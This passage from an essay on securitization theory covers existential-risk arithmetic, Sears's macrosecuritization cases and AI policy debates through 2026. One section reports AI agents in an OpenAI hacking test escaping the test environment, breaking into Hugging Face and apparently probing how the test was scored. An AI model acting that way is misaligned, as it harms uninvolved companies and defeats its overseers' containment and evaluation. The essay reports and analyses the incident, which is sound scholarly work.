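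Roe's answer on outcome is weaker than it looks, because a youth center is ordinary social policy, and Floyd suggests that this kind of response belongs with desecuritization. Roe may have shown only that a city can make people safer without securitizing anything, which doesn't contradict Aradau's account of what securitization leads to.

Loader is more convincing about process. Floyd points out that two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people in Britain with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. That is fast for a law confining a whole country, but it leaves time for debate. Loader still doubts that frightened officials would work through a list of moral criteria, or even admit that they were securitizing anything. He would put more effort into improving how ordinary politics handles danger, so that fewer people want an emergency declared.

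Slow deliberation is no guarantee against harm either. As Roe notes, a legislature can debate a cruel measure at length and then pass it.

### Climate change as a threat to humanity

Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, accepts much of the case against securitization but still wants climate change to be labelled a security issue. He objects to treating it as a matter of *national* security, because a government that does so worries about what other states will do as the world warms and spends on adapting at home when it should be cooperating to limit the warming. Martin would instead make humanity the referent object. Since security tends to take priority over other goals, he expects the label to strengthen the case for putting money and effort into climate policy.

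He would also involve the United Nations Security Council, which can give UN member states binding orders that override their other treaty obligations. These orders don't have to involve sanctions or force, and he cites the Council's resolutions on drug trafficking and terrorism.

The terrorism resolutions are an awkward precedent. Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar who also responded to Floyd, describes how the Council, only 17 days after the attacks of September 2001, ordered every member state to change its criminal law. The changes were meant to be permanent, and she argues that they left national politics little room to reconsider. Floyd concedes that her criteria, which cover only exceptional measures, may not apply to these changes.

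Naming humanity as the thing in danger doesn't determine how harsh the measures will be, so it can't guarantee that they will be tailored to the problem, as Martin wants. Floyd imagines a climate emergency in 2037, after wars and an epidemic have killed 200,000 people. The measures include heavy sanctions on states that don't comply and police surveillance of people's energy use.

It is also unclear whether the label brings the priority Martin hopes for. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd distinguishes "rhetorical" securitization, in which an audience accepts that there is a threat, from full securitization, in which someone also changes their behavior. She thinks governments and international institutions have been securitizing the climate rhetorically since 2007 but have not followed up with emergency measures. Martin could answer that many of them used the wrong label, since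 they spoke of national security.

### Small chances and unlimited stakes

Floyd's criteria are harder to apply when a danger is very unlikely but could kill everyone. Suppose scientists estimate a one-in-a-million chance that virus research will lead to a plague that kills all eight billion people. An international network proposes closing every virology laboratory in the world, which would halve the risk but delay vaccines, causing 3,000 deaths.

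A one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The closures would prevent half of these deaths, or 4,000, and cause 3,000, so they are narrowly proportionate. If the chance is one in ten million, they would prevent only 400 expected deaths and would be disproportionate. Opponents of the closures therefore have good reason to question the probability estimate.

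Now count the people who would otherwise live in the future, and suppose there are a million times as many of them as there are people alive today. The expected saving rises to about four billion lives, and a plan that killed three billion people would pass. In general, if *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes, *V* the value at stake and *H* the harm the measure does, the measure is proportionate when

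*p* × *r* × *V* > *H*.

If *V* has no limit, the left side is larger than any finite harm as long as *p* and *r* are above zero. The closures would therefore pass even if the chance were one in a trillion.

Without proportionality, the test of success is also weaker. Because that test only compares a measure with its alternatives, Floyd relies on proportionality to rule out desperate measures that hurt bystanders. She follows the philosopher Helen Frowe, who argues that serious harm to bystanders is hard to justify when it is unlikely to achieve the good end. But a slight chance of an unlimited good still outweighs any finite harm. The test of success would still rule out the closures if a treaty on laboratory safety reduced the risk just as much, but not if the treaty did very slightly worse, however much gentler it was.

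The proportionality test can again rule out an emergency measure when the measure might itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose one country refuses to close its laboratories, and bombing them would carry a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone. That is twice the risk that closing every laboratory would remove, and the stakes are the same on both sides, so the bombing would be disproportionate. But nobody can estimate probabilities this small well enough to rely on the comparison.

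Floyd's best protection against this arithmetic is the phrase "sufficiently high probability", because a danger has to meet that condition before anyone weighs its stakes. A one-in-a-million chance would fail on most readings. But her wording gives no number, and the network could argue that a lower probability is sufficient when more is at stake, so the threshold helps only if people reject that argument.

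The human rights condition also applies however large the danger is. But Floyd allows that a wrongful act such as torture might sometimes be excusable under extreme duress, and an official who believes that humanity is about to end will probably feel such duress.

Other criteria become hard to apply. Requiring a worthy object of protection and a sincere speaker rules out little, because humanity plainly deserves protection and a fanatic can be sincere. The emergency should end when the threat is gone, but a year without a plague looks the same whether the closures worked or no plague was coming. The duty to securitize has a similar problem. A health ministry can watch ordinary measures fail against dengue, but a clear failure to prevent extinction would come too late to act on. The network would have to wait for that evidence, or claim that its case is like the missiles and skip the ordinary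 measures.

Floyd wants whoever declares an existential threat to set out the reasons and evidence in public and weigh them as a reasonable person would, using records of earlier cases as a guide, but human extinction has no earlier cases. *Collective securitization in the EU* (Floyd, 2018) asks whether a group needs unanimity to securitize justly, or only a majority. Unanimity would let the country with the most dangerous laboratory block laboratory closures, while a majority could impose them on a country that had honestly reached a lower estimate of the risk.

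She has also raised the possibility of using courts. A court could find out whether the network had considered a treaty and whether its inspectors had mistreated anyone. But it could judge no better than the network whether the chance of a plague was one in a million or one in a billion.

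## Humanity as the thing to be protected

The virology network claimed to act for all eight billion people alive. Most securitizing actors speak for a state or a people, and *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) gives two reasons. Political communities of that size easily come to see one another as threats, and their leaders can find an audience. Humanity as a whole has no parliament that someone declaring a threat to the species could address.

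### Securitization above the state

Some declarations are macrosecuritizations, in which the referent object is larger than a state. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, quotes Buzan and Wæver's description of an overarching securitization that "relates, organises and possibly subsumes a host of other middle-level securitisations".

The Cold War is one of their examples. Western governments said that communism endangered the free world, and Soviet leaders said that imperialism endangered socialism. Once allies had accepted a threat on that scale, they treated local disputes as subordinate to it. Suppose dock workers in a small country go on strike over wages in 1960. If the government calls them communists, it can ask its allies for money and police advisers without first having to show that the strike is dangerous. Meanwhile,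 two members of the same alliance that both claim an island will hear that their quarrel has to wait. The larger threat has changed how important each dispute is, although the disputes themselves are the same.

The war on terror worked similarly after September 2001, when governments with very different armed opponents could all describe them as terrorists. According to Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), Buzan and Wæver also saw it as a move to show American dominance. An opponent can help to sustain such a declaration. George W. Bush spoke of a "crusade" once, in the days after the attacks, and quickly backed away from the word, but Buzan and Wæver counted at least five occasions on which Osama bin Laden cited it.

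Vuori also lists the campaign against nuclear weapons and the response to climate change as candidates from their article. Only these two clearly have all of humanity as their referent object. The Cold War and the war on terror each set one part of humanity against another, which may be why they took hold much more firmly. Uchaev and Kvartalnov conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded.

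### Sears's case for existential security

In *Existential Security* (2020), the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argued that governments should make the survival of humanity the center of security policy. He was concerned with dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. His category is wider than Bostrom's, which leaves out a collapse from which humanity could recover.

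Sears found serious limitations in the two existing frameworks. National security protects a state, usually against other states, and he thought that applying it to existential threats could make them worse. Human security, which United Nations officials promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears proposed a framework called existential security, in which states and global institutions would protect humankind through mutual restraint and greater resilience, and plan for generations ahead.

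Sears also argued that people now have weapons that can cause destruction on a planetary scale, but still rely on national armies and the balance of power for protection. No state can survive a catastrophe that kills everyone, so each state's survival depends on the restraint of the others. Sears used securitization theory to ask why the largest dangers so rarely get emergency treatment, whereas Wæver had used it to argue for treating fewer issues as security matters.

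### Why states fail to act for humanity

Sears took up this question in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023). He died the following March, before he could turn it into a book.

Sears used "macrosecuritization failure" to mean that states repeatedly take no extraordinary measures to protect humanity from threats to its survival. His bar for success is higher than the Copenhagen School's because it requires states to take such measures, not just an audience to accept the case for them.

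No world government exists to speak for humanity and enforce its decisions, so Sears thought the great powers decide the matter among themselves. In another paper he defined a great power as a state whose own capabilities threaten humanity's existence. He assessed eight leading states and found that only China, Russia and the United States met this standard. By that count, those three governments are the decisive audience for a declaration that humanity faces an existential threat.

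The great powers' governments hear two competing narratives. In humanity securitization, everyone is in danger and the great powers must restrain themselves together. In national securitization, the nation is in danger from a rival and must keep up its strength. Suppose two rival governments could put a new weapon under joint control. One of them estimates that without control there is a 5% chance of a war that kills everyone. Control would remove that danger but create a 20% chance that the rival cheats and conquers its state. If the government wants the state to survive, control raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 20%, so it refuses. If it wants humanity to survive, control lowers the chance from 5% to zero, because people would survive a conquest, so it agrees. The government can reach opposite decisions from the same estimates, depending on its referent object.

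Sears proposed three variables to explain which narrative wins:

- The stability of the distribution of power. A government that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to worry about relative strength.
- The power and interests of domestic securitizing actors. Generals may have easier access to the cabinet than scientists do.
- The beliefs of political leaders about threats. A leader may simply find the rival more frightening than the weapon.

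When these conditions favor the national narrative, he concluded, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of an existential threat, and macrosecuritization fails.

### Control of atomic energy, 1942–1946

Sears's earliest case begins before anyone had a working atomic bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project to build one, hoping to prevent an arms race. They rejected the idea and ordered inquiries to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

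In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet governments agreed in Moscow to work for atomic control through the United Nations, and in January 1946 the General Assembly unanimously passed its first resolution, which created an Atomic Energy Commission. By the Copenhagen School's standard, an audience had arguably accepted the threat to humanity. Yet when James Byrnes, the secretary of state, appointed a committee to prepare the American position, he asked it to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this government". Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project.

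*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plans that came next. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of March 1946 would have put the most dangerous atomic work under an international authority. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June and told the delegates they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", where "quick" means "living".

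Under Baruch's plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while its rival still had the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within days with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs first, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. At the end of the year, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on the American approach while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the report was never put into effect.

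This fits Sears's theory well. Baruch spoke about humanity, but the delegates disagreed about which country would be vulnerable and for how long. Sears's three variables also seem consistent with what happened in 1946. The wartime alliance was breaking up and one country had the only bombs. Officials whose job was to guard the secret helped to write American policy, and leaders on both sides expected the other to cheat.

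Another possible explanation is that some of the officials believed they were choosing between two dangers to their country, and did not think humanity's survival was in question. A forum post titled *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which introduces a study that builds on Sears, points out that people disagreed at the time about whether the bomb was an existential threat. In 1946 the American arsenal held only a handful of bombs, and nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb. Sears's third variable, the beliefs of leaders, covers this possibility, but if those beliefs explain the outcome, the case shows less about rivalry than it first seemed to.

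### Biological weapons and artificial intelligence

In Sears's second case, the great powers did reach an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated between 1968 and 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons.

Rivalry alone can't explain why these talks produced a treaty and the atomic talks did not, because the Cold War was still going on in 1972. The distribution of power might explain it, since it was far more stable between two blocs with large nuclear arsenals than between the former allies of 1946. A simpler explanation is that the convention's most powerful members gave up little by joining. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a country that gave them up still had its missiles. In the example of the two rivals, the 20% chance of conquest would fall close to zero, and a government would then accept control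 whichever narrative it believed.

What counts as success also matters. The convention has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret biological weapons program. The great powers had reached a consensus, but it did not protect humanity as it was supposed to.

Sears's remaining case, artificial intelligence from 2014 onward, was still open when he defended the dissertation, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears with the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) cite a newspaper report that the British government first acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI in May 2023. Sears's theory gives little reason for optimism because of the rivalry between the United States and China, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* has since identified the same tension between national and global framings of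 AI.

### How far the cases support the theory

Three cases are not many, and only two had finished. A researcher with three variables to choose from could explain almost any pair of outcomes afterwards. If Baruch had succeeded in 1946, for example, the researcher could have credited Hiroshima's effect on leaders' beliefs.

Part of the theory also comes close to being true by definition. Sears found that great power consensus or rivalry is the central dynamic behind success or failure. But if success means that the leading states take extraordinary action together, they can hardly achieve it without a consensus. The three variables explain more, because someone could in principle measure them before the outcome is known. A fair test would require measuring them that way in more cases, including those where the great powers agreed.

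The ozone layer would be an awkward case on that list. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying it. The great powers took part, and people everywhere are safer as a result. But the governments used a treaty, deadlines and trade rules, which are ordinary tools of politics. A strict reading of Sears's definition makes this a macrosecuritization failure, because nobody took extraordinary action. Calling it a success because the danger shrank would mean judging it by whether the problem got better instead of whether states took emergency measures.

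I don't think Sears's defenders can

 avoid this choice, a critic might say, and the critic would be right. The more useful measure is probably whether the danger shrank. In that case, though, the ozone agreement is evidence for Wæver, who wanted people to handle environmental problems through environmental politics.

### Dangers that governments treat as permanent

Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a different explanation of failure, based on how people think about time. Modern politics mostly assumes that humanity's time won't run out, and the system of sovereign states depends on that assumption. Someone who declares that humanity's time may run out therefore casts doubt on the state system as well, and the officials who hear the declaration work for states. These officials tend to "eternalize" the danger, which means interpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and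 Kvartalnov find this in the atomic talks of the 1940s and in the debates on climate cooperation between 1987 and 1992.

The climate case helps distinguish their theory from Sears's. Those debates took place as the Cold War was ending, when great-power rivalry was unusually low. If rivalry were the main obstacle, this should have been a good time to securitize the climate on humanity's behalf. The result was the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which sounds more like a plan for managing a condition than a response to an emergency. It aims to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, within a time frame that lets economic development continue sustainably.

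Corry would call it riskification and deny that anyone had failed. His description fits the convention as well as theirs does. To choose between them, a historian would need to know whether the negotiators ever believed that climate change could end humanity. If they did and then talked themselves out of it, they eternalized the danger, but Corry's description is better if they had always thought of it as a long-term risk.

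Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, focuses on nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. He cites a wargame about an American–Chinese war over Taiwan, in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. He argues that states running such risks cannot be acting for the sake of survival. He explains their behavior by ontological security, a state's need for a stable idea of what it is. On his account, nuclear powers keep up a dangerous routine because giving it up would unsettle that idea. NATO declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist, which he takes as a sign that the weapons have become part of its identity.

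Lewis-Jones draws his conclusion too quickly. The government in the earlier example was trying to survive when it accepted a 5% chance of annihilation to avoid a 20% chance of conquest. A real nuclear power may badly misjudge such risks, but misjudging risk is different from being attached to an identity. To support his argument, Lewis-Jones would need a case in which leaders believed disarmament was safer and still refused it.

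He wants the great powers to replace deterrence with "common security", in which adversaries seek safety with each other instead of against each other. He concedes that this will happen only if states come to see it as serving their own national security. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves* he suggests that a supranational body, probably the UN Security Council, might have to take control of thermonuclear weapons. He thinks Floyd's criteria might even make a world government with a monopoly on nuclear force morally mandatory. The Security Council's five permanent members, each of which has a veto, are the same five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

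### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry are wary of proposals like this. They credit Sears with opening a necessary discussion, but they think that securitizing humanity carries dangers of its own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Humanity" has no settled boundaries, and people who spoke in its name have sometimes left others out of it.
2. Anyone who says that humanity needs protection is making a securitizing move. The speaker does more than report a fact about modern weapons, because he or she also presents humanity as a single thing with a single interest.
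3. The world consists of many unequal political communities. Every speaker belongs to one of them, and none has a mandate from all the others.
4. The language of security grew up around sovereign states, and it brings with it the idea of an emergency and of a sovereign who decides what the emergency requires.
5. Whoever succeeds in speaking for humanity therefore gains the power to choose what humanity needs, and the likeliest people to succeed are those who already dominate international politics.

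They add that existential risk makes this power hard to limit, because a threat can pass but there will always be conditions that could one day lead to harm. They treat Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), an essay on technologies that could devastate civilization, as a cautionary example. In their reading, its argument leads to surveillance of the whole planet and policing of people before they have done anything.

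Sears accepted that nobody has a mandate from all of humanity, since his theory begins from the absence of any world authority. Baruch is also a good example for Hobson and Corry, because he offered the world a choice between life and death on terms that let his own country keep the only bombs during the transition. Vuori observes that people who speak of global security often present their claims as if they had no particular author, which makes national interests like these harder to see. A government could even use Bostrom's definition of existential risk to claim that a rival's permanent victory would destroy humanity's potential, and so state all its reasons for national securitization in humanity's name.

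The claim that security language must bring a sovereign with it is less certain, and Hobson and Corry phrase part of it as a question. Sears wanted mutual restraint, which would bind the most heavily armed states more than anyone else. Speaking for humanity also doesn't reliably bring power, since Bohr tried it and was investigated for it.

The best reply from Sears's position is that the alternative has already put everyone in danger. Governments that set out to protect only their own nations built today's nuclear arsenals, and turned down the chance to control them when there were still only a few bombs. No one authorized them to take that risk on behalf of others. A farmer in Paraguay has no vote in Washington, Moscow or Beijing, yet smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war between them could cool the planet and ruin her harvest. A few governments already hold power over humanity without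 its consent, and they will keep it if everyone else declines to speak for humanity for lack of a mandate.

Hobson and Corry could accept all of this and still object that the failures of national security don't make a global version safer. An authority strong enough to disarm the great powers would have no equal left to restrain it. That is true, but it is a much stronger objection to a world government than to a treaty under which rivals inspect each other. One practical test of anyone who claims to speak for humanity is what their own country would give up before others had to. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the end, and Gromyko's would have required the immediate destruction of weapons the Soviet Union didn't have.

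## Artificial intelligence as a threat to the nation or to humanity

Suppose a science adviser tells the cabinet that artificial intelligence is an existential threat, and the defense minister agrees. The adviser means that a powerful enough AI system could escape control and kill everyone, whichever country built it, so she proposes a law to slow down the country's largest AI laboratory. The minister means that a rival country might build such a system first and use it to conquer theirs, so he wants money to speed the laboratory up.

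Both have made a securitizing move in the same words, but her referent object is humanity and his is the nation. Sears expected the national version to win wherever great powers distrust one another. The cabinet could vote unanimously that AI is an existential threat without deciding what to do about the laboratory.

### Threat and risk in American documents

For *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells looked in the United States for claims that AI threatens the nation and claims that it threatens humanity. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. They labeled passages by topic, using 30 codes, and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

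"Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. Writers tended to discuss regulation when they described a risk and militarization when they described an adversary. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, a ratio of more than nine to one. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, which only partly explains the difference. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, while "regulation" appeared with it once.

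The choice of language depended partly on the author's job. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of the codes in Biden's order and 3.34% in the commission's report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% and 10.67%, respectively. The commission also referred to China 696 times. The party in power may matter too, since most of the threat-oriented documents came from Donald Trump's first term. However, there were too few to tell. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue, with no security language of either kind.

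Scientists and technical groups mostly made humanity the referent object. In 2023, for example, a statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat language because it concerns extinction and calls for urgent action. But its single sentence contains "risk" and "risks", never "threat", and proposes no particular measure, so another reader could reasonably have classified it as risk language.

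The sample also includes only two press outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*, and every text concerns the United States. A long official report can contribute hundreds of codes and a one-sentence statement only a handful, so the totals may mostly reflect the longest documents. The method can't show whether any audience accepted what it heard.

Their most useful argument is that measures meant to protect a nation can also protect the rest of humanity. A government that fears Chinese spies might make its AI companies guard their models' weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. This would also keep the models from terrorists, which protects people everywhere. A government might also restrict what models reveal about biology to protect its own citizens, and make foreigners safer as well. But a government that expects a rival to gain an unbeatable lead might bomb the rival's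 data centers. The adviser and the minister could therefore agree on guarding the weights and still disagree about how fast the laboratory should work.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

One technical writer in the sample, Leopold Aschenbrenner, sided with the minister. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must reach superintelligence before China, through a national effort he called "the Project". He used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three concerned a race with China, and only one clearly concerned the danger from AI itself.

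These counts show what he emphasized, but they can't show that he was wrong. If China is the nearer danger, an accurate essay would mention it more often. Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make people safer. He thought that with enough time, researchers could solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on it, but a country two months ahead could not.

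The weak point in this argument is that a government might never use its lead that way. American officials kept developing the atomic bomb after Germany's project had failed. Officials who had spent years calling an AI lead essential to national survival would have to desecuritize the issue just when they were closest to their goal.

Aschenbrenner also believed that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If he was right, a nuclear-armed rival would have a reason to attack before the Project was finished. That danger might make an agreement easier to reach, because neither side could be sure of winning the race or surviving it. Unlike Baruch and Gromyko, who argued over who would disarm first, negotiators today have no superintelligence to give up.

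He hardly considered such an agreement. He ruled out a pause because of the race, and then argued for racing because a pause was impossible. An essay like this can also help create the situation it describes, since officials in Beijing can read it and may speed up their own work if they believe Washington is about to begin the Project.

His defenders have a good reply, that cooperation can be desirable without being achievable. Sears's cases don't show that leaders would accept AI as a threat to humanity. If they won't, national security officials may be the only people who can get any safety measure through a government that distrusts the rest of the AI safety movement. That is a reason to talk to those officials, but it doesn't follow that they should begin the Project, although one defender expected such talks to more or less lead to it.

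### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute reject how people have used both versions. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have invoked an alleged arms race and "speculative" existential risks to take over the public's decision about how much danger, including how many deaths, to tolerate from a technology.

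They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on nuclear power. Starr recommended that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for 0.1. He held that technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and let others decide which ones to accept.

Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now do both jobs, and give the term "safety case" as an example. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Somebody has to set the acceptable level of risk beforehand. AI developers have used the term for claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying the risk or defining a catastrophe. A defense official who knows the older meaning might approve a system that nobody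 has tested to that standard.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty under international law to act on the extinction warnings by regulating AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

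A survey of opinions can't supply the kind of figure that Starr wanted. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's valves will fail, but nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction in the same way. Anyone who demands a verified number before acting on that danger will never act. But without such a number, precaution has no obvious upper limit and could extend to closing virology laboratories worldwide.

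Druzin and colleagues place the duty to regulate on states, so they could agree with Khlaaf and West about who should decide. Khlaaf and West's accusation also applies better to some of its targets than to others. A company that cites China while selling a model to an army profits from a lower safety standard, but a safety group that wants development to slow down doesn't obviously benefit from one.

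### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased and newer models could hack. According to the company's account, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, AI agents exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI thought the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they seemed mainly to be finding out how the test was scored.

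A year earlier, Khlaaf and West had criticized the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to such models. After July, anyone who feared losing control of AI could point to agents that had left a test and attacked a real company on their own initiative. The attack fell far short of human extinction. The incident also illustrated Khlaaf and West's complaint about who decides, because OpenAI chose how much risk to take and Hugging Face was harmed as a result.

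The attack didn't fit the story of a foreign enemy either. The agents belonged to an American company. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, later said his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. A supporter of an American lead in AI could answer that the United States needs less restricted tools of its own. In Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Delangue concluded that the world needs more open-source AI.

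### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories of an early version included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their audience was the United States government, which they asked to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

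The signers warned that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, but they did not say whose survival was at stake. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi, a supporter, thought this was a shrewd choice because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. They could also sign without wanting a slowdown now, because the request was only to prepare for one.

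Some signers added in personal comments what the letter had left out. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic called an American-backed effort "existential" for the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of all. The Decoder also quotes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. An official who read only the signatures couldn't tell which threat the government was supposed to accept.

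By the Copenhagen School's standard, this was barely a securitizing move, because the signers named no referent object and did not ask anyone to break a rule. Preparing for a danger that may never occur is closer to Corry's riskification. The government had already taken harsher steps, citing national security. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and suggests that the signers may have chosen careful language with such rules in mind.

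The signers wanted the government's help partly because they thought no company could safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each fears that the others will overtake it if it slows down first. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state lawmakers instead told the laboratories to set up a pacing agreement among themselves immediately.

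### The Security Council divides

Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that AI could threaten humanity. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" and Altman's that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, speakers at an earlier Council debate had said that misuse of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity.

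The measures Amodei proposed were modest for a danger of that size. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that they included a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways for states to check one another's commitments, common standards for testing models and a system for reporting incidents. Governments could adopt all of these through ordinary diplomacy.

The audience was divided. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments couldn't ignore the two executives "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks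 as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and equal attention to development and security, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports.

In Roe's terms, Kratsios rejected the mobilization more plainly than the identification, since he could refuse the remedy without denying the danger. His refusal mattered more than Miliband's support because the United States can veto the Council's decisions and, according to Sears's theory, belongs to the small group of great powers whose acceptance counts.

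Altman conceded part of Khlaaf and West's case when he told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, went further, saying in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* that governments shouldn't accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the companies chose to race.

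Amodei's statements partly support Bengio. In July he signed a letter about the intense pressure on each company not to slow down by itself, and in September he promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make its systems safe. He could answer that Anthropic's restraint would not stop anyone else. That is a sound reason to want common rules, but it doesn't justify Anthropic waiting for them.

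### Talks with Beijing and an accord in Washington

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met the same week. Before the summit, Reuters reported that their governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Each government was both a securitizing actor and the other's audience. Each could take part for the sake of its own country, but the proposed measure was still cooperative, much like the national safeguards that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thought could protect everyone.

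The United States announced the incident channel on 25 September together with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The choice of name could affect what the delegates discuss. A dialogue about superintelligence might leave out a less capable system that helps somebody engineer a virus, while a dialogue about AI could cover almost anything, including trade in computer chips. The two sides planned their next exchange for no later than November.

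On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, the president and the companies were both the actors and the only audience whose acceptance they needed. Its measures would suit either referent object, the nation or humanity, since an auditor could look for stolen weights or for a model that evades control. They are also ordinary tools of corporate management, and adopting them did not require anyone to suspend a rule. If a company later dismissed its auditor, it would break a promise to the president, but the accord would give nobody a legal means of stopping it.

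## Pivotal acts: stopping rival AI projects in humanity's name

The employees' letter and the speeches to the Security Council made requests that governments were free to refuse. Some writers on AI safety have considered a plan that doesn't need anyone's agreement. The first group to build a superintelligence it can control would use it to stop every other group from building one. They call such a step a pivotal act, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

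### What makes an act pivotal

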